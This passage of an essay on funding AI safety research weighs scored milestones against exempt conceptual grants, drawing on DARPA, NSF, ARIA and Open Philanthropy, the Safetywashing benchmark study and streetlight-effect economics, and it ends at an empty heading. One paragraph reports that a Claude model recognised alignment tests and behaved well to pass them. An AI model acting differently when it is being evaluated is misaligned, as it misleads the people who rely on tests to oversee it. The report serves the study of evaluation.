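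Research on language was more vulnerable to losing funding. In 1966 John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, wrote a pessimistic report on machine translation for the National Academies of Sciences. Three years later he compared the attraction of speech recognition to that of "schemes for turning water into gasoline". Funders had little interest in computational linguistics from 1970 to 1986, apart from one more attempt at speech recognition between 1972 and 1975.

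Funding resumed as a scored competition, which Allen Sears, a DARPA manager with a small budget, proposed in 1985. Teams would transcribe recordings they had not seen before, the team that got the most words right would win the grant, and every team had to share its methods. His colleague Charles Wayne held the first contest in 1987 with two entrants. Carnegie Mellon entered a system of hand-written rules, and BBN, a company, entered a statistical model of a kind linguists had dismissed as "dumb engineering". The statistical model won narrowly that year and decisively the next, when five more teams joined.

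This is the best evidence for the argument from fair access. The count of correct words went against the experts' opinion, and one of DARPA's favourite universities lost. BBN was already known, but its method was unfashionable, and a panel of linguists might well have rejected it.

Common scoring then spread to information retrieval, computer vision and most of the rest of AI. Koch and Peterson credit it with turning a field of feuding schools into a productive one. Faster computers also helped, since the winning type of model had existed since the 1960s but needed more data and processing power than anyone had at the time. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" because they worked even though researchers broke a basic rule of statistics by publishing their test data for everyone to use instead of locking it away.

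Koch and Peterson also blame benchmarks for narrowing the field. If a paper needs a record score to count as significant, its author's safest choice is to make a small improvement to the method that holds the record. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Its design was close to that of a 1989 network, but it had 60 million adjustable parameters instead of 10,000. From 2013, publications on neural networks rose sharply, and work on rival methods stagnated.

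Researchers had been competing on common scores for 25 years before the field narrowed. Several different methods flourished in that period, while journals and theorists still gave weight to things such as how much data a method needed. The field narrowed once bigger networks became a dependable way to raise the score and large companies could pay for them. A funder who uses scores can therefore expect them to reduce the variety of methods most when one approach starts to win every time.

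Bigger networks also weakened the argument from fair access. A good idea may no longer be enough to beat a record set with millions of dollars of computing. Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *Position*, argues that leaderboards now favour groups with large budgets and staffs. He suggests that researchers should instead state what pattern their idea predicts in a modern AI system and design the simplest experiment that could reveal it. A small team could afford such an experiment, and it could serve as a milestone once the idea is precise enough to make a prediction.

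It's harder to say what DARPA's success implies for conceptual research, because everyone already knew what a correct transcript was. The competition worked by setting aside the question of what intelligence is, which nobody could answer, and scoring transcripts, which anyone could do. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* regards this as a loss, because early AI researchers were trying to understand cognition and the field put that on hold to pursue more legible metrics. Researchers could build speech recognition without knowing what intelligence is, but a team that wants to know whether a network has goals, and what they are, cannot avoid the question so easily.

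### Accounting for other people's money

Sears wanted DARPA to see at once what it was getting for its money. Donors and taxpayers can reasonably want the same from anyone who funds AI safety on their behalf, and few of them can judge the research themselves. If funders can tell them only that the grantees are clever and seem confident, donors and taxpayers are in much the same position as DARPA's managers in the 1970s.

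In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) argue that governments should measure AI systems continuously and use the results to set research priorities as well as to regulate. At the time, governments learned about AI mainly by calling experts together, which Whittlestone and Clark thought was too slow and haphazard. They predicted that if governments didn't do the measuring, companies would pay for measurements that served narrow commercial interests. Their subject was the oversight of AI systems, not grants, but the warning applies to safety funders too. If public funders leave it to others to devise the tests, AI companies will have a large say in what counts as safe.

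Accountability also requires a funder to be able to stop failing work. To see how much this can save, suppose a charity supports ten projects at £100,000 a year each for five years, and two of them would succeed if they ran to the end. With no test, it spends £5 million, or £2.5 million for each success. If a test after one year stops three-quarters of the failing projects but also, by mistake, a quarter of the good ones, then on average the charity spends £2.4 million and gets one and a half successes, at £1.6 million each. It can spend the savings on new projects.

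The test can be fairly inaccurate and still be worth its cost. If it stops three-quarters of the failing projects, it only has to stop fewer than about 57% of the good ones. But if it stops three-quarters of the good ones too, it is no better than choosing projects by lottery, and each success costs £4 million. A first-year test of resistance to jailbreaks should easily be accurate enough, but nobody knows whether any first-year test would be for the project on goals.

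Researchers can also suffer when their funders have no way to measure progress. A funder who can't tell good projects from bad ones may keep funding all of them until someone like Pierce loses patience, and then cut nearly everything. The long funding shortage after 1970 hurt useful ideas along with hopeless ones. A few years of modest but measurable progress might have given somebody at DARPA a reason to keep funding part of the field.

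### Safety scores that track capability

These arguments are much weaker if a safety score measures something other than safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked whether popular safety benchmarks mostly measured a model's general capability. They collected 26 chat models' results on twelve tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and put them on a common scale. They then scored each model's capability using the first principal component, the weighted combination of results that best captured the differences between the models. This component accounted for 71% of the variation.

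They then compared the models' capability ranking with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, −100% means one is the reverse of the other, and zero means they are unrelated. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 40% as low. For comparison, scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance tests, have a correlation of 81.5%. The table gives some of the results, with every benchmark scored so that higher means safer.

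| Benchmark | What a high score is supposed to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats social groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resists jailbreaks written by people | −31.4% |
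| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks in Ren and colleagues' study closely tracked models' general capabilities or training compute. A team that had promised a higher score on TruthfulQA could often have delivered it by switching to a more capable model. Ren and colleagues call presenting such general improvements as safety progress "safetywashing", and they list the wish to please grantmakers among its causes. One defence is ARIA's requirement that applicants forecast how general improvements in AI would change their metrics.

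The study's findings are fairly favorable to the hypothetical jailbreak project. More capable models were, if anything, slightly easier to jailbreak, so the project's team could not improve its results just by waiting for a more capable model. But a low correlation between benchmark scores and capability shows only that the benchmark measures something other than capability, not that it is a good benchmark.

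Sometimes a small change to a measure makes it much better. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 80% of the time when it claims to be 80% sure. Researchers often use the Brier score, which in a simple version is the average squared gap between the model's stated confidence and what happened, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. If a model always states the same confidence *c*, and a proportion *p* of its answers are right, its score is

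*(c − p)² + p(1 − p)*

The Brier score adds calibration error to a second term that depends only on accuracy, and lower scores are better. A model that assigns 60% confidence to its answers and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but it scores 0.24. An overconfident model that assigns 90% confidence and is right 80% of the time gets a better score of 0.17. In the study, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy across language models, while a measure of calibration error alone had a 20.1% correlation.

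Ren and colleagues want better measurement, not less of it. They found that plausible verbal arguments were a poor guide to which benchmarks would track capability, and they call alignment theory a counterproductive guide for safety research in machine learning. Their data don't establish the claim about alignment theory, because they left out subjects such as transparency, which had no well-established benchmarks, and so could not compare scored work with unscored work. Before they could calculate anything, they also had to take the valuable conceptual step of deciding that an improvement which comes with any better model should not count as progress on safety.

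The correlations date from 2024, when Llama 3 70B was among the most capable models in the sample, and they can change. The study suggests that some older tests with misleading text and images had measured something distinctive in earlier models but no longer did. A milestone set at the start of a three-year grant may therefore no longer make sense by the time the grant ends.

In 2025 Anthropic found a different fault in its safety tests. When it ran its existing alignment tests on a new model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. According to Nanda and colleagues, the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well in order to pass them. Lindsey's team used a single pair of contrasting prompts to identify a pattern of internal activity that went with this recognition. When they subtracted the pattern while the model ran, the rate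 of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. That figure is uncertain because the method only partly suppressed the recognition and may have had side effects. Defenders of measurement can point out that it took another measurement to expose the fault, but a funder whose milestone was a score of 0% would already have paid.

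## The case for mixed portfolios and exemptions

A funder can set different terms for different grants. It can pay the jailbreak team for getting below 25 successful prompts out of 500, and use other terms for the team that studies goals. People who favour a mixed portfolio would judge research by a score where a fair one exists, and exempt some conceptual research from scoring, either entirely or for a set time.

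Supporters of mixed portfolios and exemptions can accept much of what both critics and defenders of milestones argue, because the two sides take their best examples from different kinds of research. DARPA could count the correct words in a transcript, but nobody can yet measure progress in understanding what it means for a network to keep its goals. The distortion that Holmstrom and Milgrom describe arises when one person divides effort between a rewarded task and an unrewarded one. If different people do the two tasks under different terms, nobody has to neglect one to be paid for the other. Researchers still choose which kind of grant to apply for, so the grants without milestones need to be secure enough to attract good people.

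### Reserving part of the budget

A funder can reserve part of its budget for projects that are not scored on measurable milestones. This protects conceptual work, which would usually lose in direct competition with scored projects. A review panel finds it easier to defend funding a project that promises a numerical result than one that promises to clarify an idea.

The US National Science Foundation (NSF), a large public funder of basic research, shows that a funder can allow such a share and barely use it. From 1990 to 2006, its programme officers could make small exploratory grants without outside review. Under the early terms, described in Seiken's *NSF Program Attempts To Address Concerns Of Peer Review Critics*, an applicant wrote two to five pages and could get up to $50,000. An officer could spend at most 5% of a programme's annual budget this way. A 2001 review found that the grants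 took up about 0.6% of the agency's operating budget, according to Wagner and Alexander's *Evaluating transformative research programmes* (2013).

In 2009 the NSF's director urged officers to spend up to 5% of their budgets on two successor schemes, one for early ideas and one for urgent research. David reports in *A Decade of Small, Fast Grants at the NSF* that their combined share never reached 3%, even in 2020, when the pandemic created a rush of urgent projects. In recent years it has barely exceeded 1%, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

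The 5% limit capped exploratory grants but didn't set aside any money for them. Officers could make none without breaking a rule, and any they made left less for ordinary grants. To reserve a share, the funder has to set a minimum. In a year with few good proposals, a minimum forces the funder to back weak ones or relabel ordinary projects as exploratory, unless it can carry the money over to the next year.

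A funder can also reserve funding for a particular kind of work. ARIA's *Funding opportunities* describes a programme on trust between AI agents with separate tracks for tools and for fundamental research. The research track is for three centres and four to twelve smaller teams, at £100,000 to £3 million each. Because the tracks are separate, theorists do not have to compete with people who promise working software. But the research track aims to turn observed security into provable guarantees, so it is a better fit for theorists who know what they want to prove than for people who are still looking for the right concept.

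### Small first grants, followed by a decision

A funder unsure about an idea can pay for a little work with few conditions and decide later whether to pay for more. ARIA's *Opportunity Seeds* (2025) comes close to this. In January 2025, it offered about ten grants of £10,000 to £500,000, lasting up to two years, for mathematical work on AI safety. Applicants could propose conceptual work on what counts as harm to a system, or constructive criticism of the assumptions behind ARIA's own Safeguarded AI programme. The main part of the application was three pages long.

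ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI* lists 15 funded projects. One is on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem that Alice abandoned in Wentworth's story. Another aims to combine the "physical stance" with the "intentional stance", which explains what a system does by attributing beliefs and goals to it. That is close to what the invented team wanted to study. But at least three of the 15 projects are building benchmarks, so money with loose conditions doesn't necessarily go to research that needs them.

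Seed holders may change their approach, and they meet the programme's director or staff at least four times a year. ARIA expects many of them to find that their approach isn't feasible, and calls this "an excellent result" if the idea was good and the method well considered. Under such terms, Alice could have honestly reported that she saw no way forward, and this would not have counted as a failure.

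Seeds are not fully exempt, though, because applicants have to propose two or three milestones. The 2025 call asked what success would look like and whether applicants had early thoughts on measuring it, "if there are ways to measure it". ARIA's *Rolling Opportunity Seeds* (2026) asked "how will you measure it?" and asked for a timeline for each milestone. It also raised the maximum project length to three years. The team that studies goals would now have more time, but would find the form harder to fill in honestly.

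The NSF's old scheme gave a small first grant to two researchers who, in the early 1990s, wanted to detect genetic material by passing it through a tiny pore. Nobody had yet suggested in the refereed literature that this could be used to sequence DNA. Wagner and Alexander trace an active field of research to that grant. Among the scheme's recipients known to have submitted an ordinary proposal based on their exploratory work, 73% won funding, 18% were turned down, and the rest were still waiting. In 2005, the NSF funded less than about a quarter of ordinary reviewed proposals. The gap doesn't show that the first grants caused the later success, because the officers had picked people they thought promising.

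The weak point of an exemption is the decision at the end. If the second panel wants a number, the researcher will work towards it from the first day, and the exemption will only have postponed the milestone. The decision can also come too early for slow work. ARIA planned to sign contracts for the theory strand of its programme by about September 2024 and to decide on a second phase the following March, after roughly six months of work. The second phase was to have £1.9 million, compared with up to £3.5 million for the first, and to concentrate on a single solution, so a slow and original project could easily have lost out.

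The funder may also change its mind for reasons unrelated to the work. ARIA funded up to five teams for three and a half months to write full proposals for its £18 million machine-learning grant, then cancelled the grant as part of a change in strategy.

Exploratory grants can still have milestones. DARPA's *Disruptioneering* (2025) describes quick, small investments as part of an "overall balanced portfolio". DARPA aims to start each one within 120 days of announcing the topic, and a second phase may depend on the outcome of the first. It still sets goals and metrics for every topic and pays teams fixed sums as they complete agreed milestones. The portfolio mixes large and small projects, but all of them must show progress in much the same way.

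Some AI safety funders also use grant size to separate exploratory work from larger projects. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* offers up to $300,000 for exploratory research, pilot studies or focused technical work, and $300,000 to $1 million for more ambitious or collaborative projects. Smaller grants limit what the funder can lose, but they help conceptual researchers only if reviewers also ask for different evidence.

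### Paying for someone's time

Another DARPA scheme, Advanced Research Concepts, comes closer to a real exemption. It pays up to $300,000 for the equivalent of one person's full-time work for a year on a new idea. DARPA's *ARC FAQs* lists the common milestones for one topic, purifying rare earth elements, as a kick-off meeting, quarterly technical reports and a final report. Payment depends on the named researchers continuing to work on the idea for the promised hours. On these terms, a researcher who works those hours and shows that the idea is hopeless should still be paid in full.

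This is roughly the best arrangement in Gross and Bergstrom's model when a funder can observe effort. The near full-time rule serves the same purpose as Holmstrom and Milgrom's limits on outside activities.

DARPA chooses the scheme's topics, so researchers can't use it to pursue any question they like. The topics listed in DARPA's *Advanced Research Concepts (ARC)* include safe and assured robots for open environments. A year may be long enough to test an idea about robots but too short to find out what a goal is. Fuller support would let Alice move from latent knowledge to another problem without a new application, which would protect her if her most important finding was that she had been asking the wrong question.

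A funder that chooses people risks picking those it already knows, as DARPA did for decades, or paying someone who has run out of ideas. ARIA tries to widen its pool of applicants by inviting people without an institution and promising to give more weight to their idea and motivation than to their CV. But its director still has to judge motivation, which people recognise more easily in those who resemble them.

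ARIA's ordinary terms already include a small protection for people. If ARIA has agreed to pay for a student's whole doctorate and then ends the project early, it keeps paying the student, who works out a new scope with the supervisor. Making the same promise to conceptual researchers would make it much easier for them to admit that a project had failed.

### Milestones on process

A funder that wants dates and checks can ask for steps in an inquiry without asking for a score. The team that studies goals might agree to this:

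*By 31 March, state two definitions of goal stability and describe a case on which they disagree. By 30 June, give the strongest counterexample to each. By 30 September, decide in writing whether to continue, change the question or stop, and give reasons.*

If the team failed to find a case that separates its definitions, it would learn that it had only one definition. It could also meet every milestone by showing that the distinction between beliefs and goals doesn't hold in neural networks, a result that neither of the milestones it drafted earlier allowed for.

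ARIA's theory strand is the closest real example. ARIA asked applicants to compare two or three approaches and to explain how the work differed from what they would do without its money. It lists 22 projects under the strand, including one called "Philosophical Applied Category Theory" by an independent researcher.

ARIA said the survey it planned for its theory grantees was meant to approximate each project's "Shapley value". This measure from game theory averages what each member adds to a group over every order in which the members could join. Suppose one team supplies a definition and another proves a theorem about it. Either result alone is worth nothing, and the two together are worth 10. The first team to join adds nothing and the second adds 10, so each team's average is 5. The team with the definition gets half the credit even though it proved nothing, which makes the measure attractive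 for conceptual work. But nobody can calculate the Shapley value for real research, and a survey of colleagues is only a proxy for it.

Process milestones fail when the steps become a routine. Counterexamples can take little effort to produce, and the one about the medical system and the harmful drug takes two sentences to describe. A team could propose a weak definition every spring and refute it every summer. The funder therefore needs someone who can tell whether a counterexample matters, though expert judgement also has faults.

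People are also reluctant to stop a project when stopping ends their salaries. A funder can make the decision easier by letting them spend the rest of the grant on another question. It can also avoid treating doubt as failure. ARIA rates its projects green, amber or red each quarter, and tells grantees that many will spend much of their time on amber, which means credible progress with known uncertainties. The reporting burden is light, at two to four hours a quarter plus an hour-long meeting by ARIA's estimate.

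### Prizes paid afterwards

With a prize, the funder pays for a result once it exists, so nobody has to promise anything in advance. The funder can reward an unknown person who used an unfashionable method, or a result that no one thought to ask for. ARIA lists prizes among the mechanisms it may use, though it funds its seeds through grants and contracts.

Prizes don't pay for work until it is finished, so entrants need another source of money. Suppose an attempt costs £100,000 and has a 5% chance of winning. The prize must be at least £2 million for the attempt to break even on average, and even then 95% of such attempts lose £100,000. Prizes therefore suit people with a salary from elsewhere and problems that take weeks to solve. Judges also have to decide what counts as good work, because the funder couldn't specify it in advance.

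### Twenty grants

An illustration with invented figures shows what an exempt share might be worth and how little its results may reveal. A funder has money for 20 equal grants. A scored grant succeeds 60% of the time and is then worth 1, so it is worth 0.6 on average. An exploratory grant is worth 15 if it succeeds. If its chance of success is *p*, it matches the scored grant when

*15p = 0.6, or p = 4%*

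The table compares a portfolio of six exploratory grants and 14 scored ones with a portfolio of 20 scored grants, which are worth 12 on average.

| True chance that an exploratory grant succeeds | Average value of the mixed portfolio | Chance of at least one exploratory success | Chance that all six fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.9 | 26% | 74% |
| 4% | 12.0 | 22% | 78% |
| 0.5% | 8.85 | 3% | 97% |

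The exemption gains 0.9 on average if the true chance of success is 5%, and loses 3.15 if it is 0.5%. A funder who thinks one of these two figures is right should make the exploratory grants only if it is at least 78% confident in the higher one. These results assume that a conceptual success is worth 15, which is a judgement. For a funder who values a success at 30, the exemption breaks even at a 2% chance, and for one who values it at 5, at 12%.

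Taken literally, the arithmetic favours 20 exploratory grants at 5% and none at 0.5%. A mixture makes sense if returns diminish. A field produces a limited number of good conceptual proposals each year, and the fifteenth jailbreak benchmark is worth less than the first. A mixture also makes sense if a good outcome needs both kinds of work.

If all six exploratory grants fail, the funder learns little, because that result was likely whether the programme was good or bad. A funder who initially thought success rates of 5% and 0.5% per grant were equally probable should lower its confidence in the 5% rate from 50% to 43%, which is too small a change to justify closing the programme. It would take 48 failures in a row, or eight years at six grants a year, to bring that confidence below 10%. A single success among the first six would be far more informative, raising it to about 90%.

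The funder can spot trouble much sooner with scored grants. If these grants really succeed 60% of the time, the chance that five or fewer of the 14 succeed is only about 6%, so a result that low would be evidence, after just one round, that the true rate is lower.

Real exempt programmes are about this small. In *A Call for AI Safety Research*, Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, said it planned to spend about $40 million on technical safety research over five months. A 5% share of that would pay for six or seven grants of $300,000. ARIA's mathematics programme has 15 seeds. If each had a 5% chance of a major success, there would be a 46% chance that none achieved one. The NSF made 4,972 exploratory grants over 16 years, enough to estimate a success rate, but few safety funders will ever make that many.

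A funder therefore cannot hold a small exempt share to account by outcomes alone. It has to judge things it can observe sooner, such as whether the questions were good, whether people worked on them and whether they stopped when they should have. A defender of milestones can fairly object that DARPA's managers had judgement without results in the 1970s, but six results would have added almost nothing to that judgement.

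### Objections to exempt money

Exempt funding appeals to anyone who can't say what they will do, including people with no research idea to pursue. This matters a great deal when exploratory grants have only a small advantage over scored ones. In the example, if half the exploratory grants go to proposals with no chance of success, the average chance falls from 5% to 2.5%, and the funder would do better with scored grants.

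Supporters answer that a proposal can be precise without a score. The team that studies goals can state its question, explain why the obvious answers fail, and name a case that any answer must handle, such as the medical system. A funder can reject a team that does none of these things. ARIA asks its seed applicants for deep knowledge of the problem, a well-considered plan, and reasons why nobody has done the work yet.

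At the NSF, officers seem to have been too cautious. Wagner and Alexander expected about 10% of the exploratory projects to have significant outcomes and 1% to have spectacular ones. They found transformative results linked to more than 10%, and concluded that officers were still choosing projects likely to work. The evidence is fairly weak because it came from citations, interviews and the recipients' own accounts, with no control group. Wagner and Alexander also note that any success rate is hard to interpret, because too many successes suggest that officers avoided risk and too many failures suggest that they chose badly.

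Another objection is that funders will cut exempt grants first when money is short, since these have the least to show. The NSF's officers neglected their exempt grants even without a budget cut. David, who runs a small-grants programme at the Experiment Foundation, a charity, proposes managers whose only job is to make small, fast grants, so they wouldn't have to take the money from other projects. A funder could also commit the exempt share for several years. It would then be slower to close a bad programme, but if early failures reveal so little, the delay does less harm than it seems to.

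The last objection is harder to answer. Once conceptual questions have their own small fund, the people who run the main programme can say they are someone else's job. ARIA's rules encourage this separation, because a seed may not target the goals of a main programme. If all 15 seeds received the maximum, they would cost £7.5 million, about an eighth of what ARIA is spending on its main safety programme. ARIA now wants new cybersecurity teams in that programme to work in eight-week sprints, which leaves little time to ask whether they are proving the right things.

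Three of the 15 seeds involve researchers who also lead projects in the main programme's theory strand, so conceptual ideas can reach the main programme. The overlap could equally mean that seed money goes to people ARIA already knew. ARIA's willingness to pay for criticism of its main programme is a better safeguard, but only if someone has to respond to the criticism. A funder could require projects scored on milestones to respond to any finding from exempt research that bears on their measures. For example, if an exempt team studying goals shows that a system's answers can stay the same while its goals change, a project whose milestone counts unchanged answers should have to defend or replace that milestone.

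## Whether money and effort really move towards measurable problems

Exempting some research from milestones is worth the trouble only if research does drift towards measurable problems and milestones help cause the drift. So far the case for both claims has relied heavily on models and on invented researchers such as Alice and Bob. Some more direct evidence comes from a group of economists, who studied what happens to a search once everyone can see a middling success, and from AI safety funders, who have published part of what they ask for and pay for.

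### Five people and five projects

*The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) models a search in which everyone chooses one project in each of two periods. A project has a low, medium or high value, and nobody knows which until someone has tried it. People choose in turn and see earlier choices, but they learn the results only when the period ends. Any number of people can choose the same project, and each of them receives its full value. So a person who tries something new bears the whole loss from a bad result, while everybody can use a good one.

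Their example has five people and five projects. Each project has a 70% chance of being worth nothing, a 10% chance of being worth 6 and a 20% chance of being worth 15.

If people start with no information, all the projects look alike, so they lose nothing on average by spreading out. They try all five projects, and each person gets 3.6 on average. In the second period everyone moves to the best project they have found. The chance that it is worth 15 is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. Over the two periods each person can expect 14.64.

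Now suppose everybody knows from the start that one particular project is worth 6. Anyone who tries an unknown project instead gets 3.6 on average, which is 2.4 less. They also have a 20% chance of finding a project worth 15, which would bring an extra 9 in the second period. That chance is worth only 1.8 on average, and less if other people are looking too. So all five take the known project in both periods, get 12 each, and never find a top project.

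Comparing 14.64 with 12 is slightly unfair, because five unknown projects may not include a medium one. In a fairer comparison, one of the five projects is worth 6 in both cases, but people know which one only in the second. Without that knowledge, they average 15.39 and find a top project 59% of the time. Knowing which project is the medium one lowers each person's average payoff by 22%, to 12.

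A discovery is worth 9 to each of the five people, but the explorer counts only their own gain. The table gives the results if everyone knew about the medium project and some people explored anyway.

| People who explore in the first period | Average total per person | Chance of finding a top project |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0% |
| 1 | 13.32 | 20% |
| 2 | 14.28 | 36% |
| 3 | 14.95 | 49% |
| 4 | 15.39 | 59% |

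The group does best when four people explore, but each of those four would earn more by returning to the known project and leaving the exploring to the others.

Hoelzemann and colleagues point out that the effect depends on how rare top projects are. In their example, let *p* be the chance that an unknown project is worth 15, and keep the chance of a medium one at 10%. An explorer then gives up 5.4 − 15*p* on average in the first period. Exploring pays

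*for the group if 45p > 5.4 − 15p, or p > 9%*

*for the explorer if 9p > 5.4 − 15p, or p > 22.5%*

When the chance of a breakthrough is between 9% and 22.5%, everyone works on the known project even though the group would gain if somebody left it. Below 9%, the group does best if everyone stays. A funder who puts the chance of a conceptual breakthrough at 1% would therefore have no objection to everyone working on the known project, unless the breakthrough was worth far more than 15. Critics of milestones have to argue about the chance and value of a breakthrough, which can't be derived from the model.

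In this model, if one of the five projects is worthless and everybody knows which one, people avoid it and their average rises from 12.75 to 13.47. Publishing a failure therefore helps, while publishing a middling success can hurt. This is a reason to pay Alice to write up why her problem is hard.

### Gems and genes

To test whether people behave this way, Hoelzemann and colleagues ran an online experiment in December 2024 with 180 participants from a student pool in Vienna. Over 720 rounds, groups of five searched five mountains for gems. Each mountain hid a topaz (60%), a ruby (20%) or a diamond (20%), worth, for example, 1, 6 and 11. In some rounds the players could see one of the gems from the start.

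When that gem was a ruby, groups were 56% less likely to find a diamond than groups that started with no information, and they earned about 5% less. The share of hidden mountains they explored fell by 38.6 percentage points. Seeing a topaz made no significant difference. The players explored more than the model predicts, since in theory nobody should explore once a ruby is in view.

The two main results have different implications for AI safety. Earnings hardly fell, because two rubies are decent pay. If safety research is like that, a streetlight effect wastes little. Critics think it is different, because many middling results won't prevent a catastrophe that only a breakthrough could prevent. They therefore think the fall in diamonds is the result that matters.

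Competition weakened the effect. When at most three players could profit from the same mountain, a visible ruby no longer reduced earnings. It still reduced exploration by about 20 points and the chance of finding a diamond by 24.5 points, though the second estimate is statistically weak. When only one player could profit from each mountain, the effect disappeared.

The same economists then looked for the pattern in medical research, where scientists search more than 19,000 human genes for those that cause a disease. Tangier disease leaves people with very little HDL cholesterol in their blood. In 1982 a study found a moderate link to a gene called APOA1, and researchers concentrated on it. The disease comes from mutations in another gene, ABCA1, which nobody identified as the cause until 1999. By contrast, early studies of Gardner syndrome, an inherited disease of the colon, found only weak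 links. Scientists searched more widely and had found the right gene by 1991. The two diseases had similar numbers of publications.

To test this across many diseases, Hoelzemann and colleagues graded each link between a gene and a disease by the strength of its evidence. They then compared diseases whose best lead in 2000 was of medium value with those that had only weak leads. In their abstract and introduction, which give a sample of 3,864 diseases, they report that a medium lead made a later breakthrough 16 percentage points less likely and delayed it by 2.8 years. In their results section, the sample is 5,519 diseases and the effects are 11 points and 1.7 years. Both sets of figures show an effect in the same direction, but its size is uncertain.

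A disease with a middling lead might also have no excellent gene to find. The economists checked this by looking only at diseases for which somebody had made a breakthrough by 2019, and the delays were still longer. They also used the fact that scientists tend to study a human gene earlier if laboratory mice share it, because the work is cheaper. This makes it partly luck whether the convenient genes for a given disease are middling ones. The result held up, but this method has a weakness. A disease with many middling genes among the convenient ones may have fewer excellent ones, which would make breakthroughs rarer even if nobody had been distracted.

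The year-by-year record is more persuasive. After the first medium-value discovery for a disease, the number of new genes that scientists explored each year, adjusted for the number of papers, fell by about 24% of its average, with no sign of a decline beforehand. As in the laboratory, competition helped. A medium-value discovery made a breakthrough 17 percentage points less likely in the quarter of diseases with the fewest investigators, but made no significant difference in the quarter with the most.

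Parts of AI safety, such as adversarial robustness, are probably crowded enough that a newcomer who wants credit for being first has some reason to go elsewhere, though not necessarily to conceptual work.

### From visible results to milestones

None of this research is about milestones. The players and the geneticists hadn't promised a funder anything. Each chose the known project because it was their own best option, even without the kind of bonus that diverts effort in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. So researchers can crowd into known projects even when funders don't push them there, and abolishing milestones wouldn't necessarily spread them out.

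A funder could even use a condition on payment to draw people away from a crowded project. In the example with five projects, suppose a funder pays 1.5 to anyone who tries an untouched project in the first period. Four people would then find it worth exploring. The payments would total 6, and the group would gain about 17. This is a milestone on process, because the funder would only have to check that each person had tried something new, not judge the results.

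A milestone on results does the opposite and strengthens the reasons to stay with the crowd. If the funder asks for a project worth at least 6 by the end of the first period, someone who takes the known project is certain to meet the target, while someone who explores has a 30% chance.

Milestones can also affect people outside the grant. A team that reports good progress halfway through is publishing a middling success, and other teams may follow it. Hoelzemann and colleagues recommend delaying the release of interim results unless there is strong evidence that a project is a high-value lead. That would be awkward for a public funder, which has to account for its money, and withholding failures as well would be a mistake.

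Researchers may have crowded in this way around sparse autoencoders, the interpretability tool that DeepMind's team cut back on. By early 2025 these were the most widely studied way of finding features inside a model, and their mixed record is roughly what one would expect of a medium-value project. But while geneticists can look up decades later which gene mattered, nobody knows what interpretability researchers would have found if they had spread out.

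This evidence also falls short of the critics' complaint because the economists compare projects that people have tried with those they haven't, rather than measurable projects with unmeasurable ones. They would count a new benchmark for an unstudied problem as exploration, but not the work of a conceptual school that has gone over the same ground for ten years. The research on gems and genes shows that a streetlight effect can arise among sensible people, but only evidence about safety funding can show which kinds of work it favours there.

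### What one large funder asked for

Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, was unusually open about its preferences. In its $40 million *Request for Proposals* of February 2025, it sorted 21 research areas into five groups, starred its favourites, and marked the areas where it would hold proposals to a higher standard.

| Group | Areas | Favourites | Raised bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial machine learning | 5 | 4 | 0 |
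| Sophisticated misbehaviour in language models | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Model transparency | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Trust from first principles | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Alternative approaches | 2 | 0 | 2 |

In adversarial machine learning, one team tries to make an AI system behave safely while another tries to make it misbehave, which almost automatically produces a success rate. Jailbreaks, a topic in this area, were among the favourites. The bar was higher for the two areas in the last group, which were conceptual clarity about the risks of powerful AI and "new moonshots", or entirely new plans for aligning systems far more capable than people. This is much the pattern that critics would expect.

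The call also shows how a funder can redirect a particular team. The invented team that studies goals would belong under conceptual clarity, which had a raised bar. Another area, without a raised bar, was for systematic research on questions such as whether language models have stable goals and preferences. The questionnaire from the team's second draft of a milestone would have fitted well there. Open Philanthropy encouraged applicants who were considering several areas to avoid the ones with a raised bar. A sensible team would have followed that advice and applied with the questionnaire, and nobody would have recorded that a conceptual project had been lost.

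However, the stars don't always follow measurability. Benchmarks for interpretability are about as easy to score as research gets, but they had no star. Neither did research on removing dangerous knowledge from models, though it is fairly easy to test. The third area with a raised bar was the design of more transparent language models, which is demanding engineering that produces a working model. And one of the starred areas was theoretical work on estimating the probability of misbehaviour too rare to observe even by running the model many times.

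That theoretical favourite is slightly awkward for both sides. It counts against the idea that the funder wanted only experiments. But the problem is theoretical rather than conceptual, since its answer is a number and researchers can check their methods on behaviour common enough to count.

Milestones did not directly produce this ranking either, because Open Philanthropy preferred some areas over others before any applicant had written a milestone. Applicants began with a 300-word expression of interest, and those who got further sent research plans, a timeline and a budget. Open Philanthropy said its list was biased towards areas its evaluators knew and did not rank them by importance. It thought conceptual work had attracted more interest than its tractability deserved, and doubted that it could tell useful proposals from ones that missed the point.

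The doubt about tractability is the defenders' argument for working where progress is possible, but the funder's doubt about its own judgement is a reason for caution unrelated to the value of the research. A funder with the same view of tractability but more trust in its judgement might still have picked out the few good proposals.

### What the money has paid for

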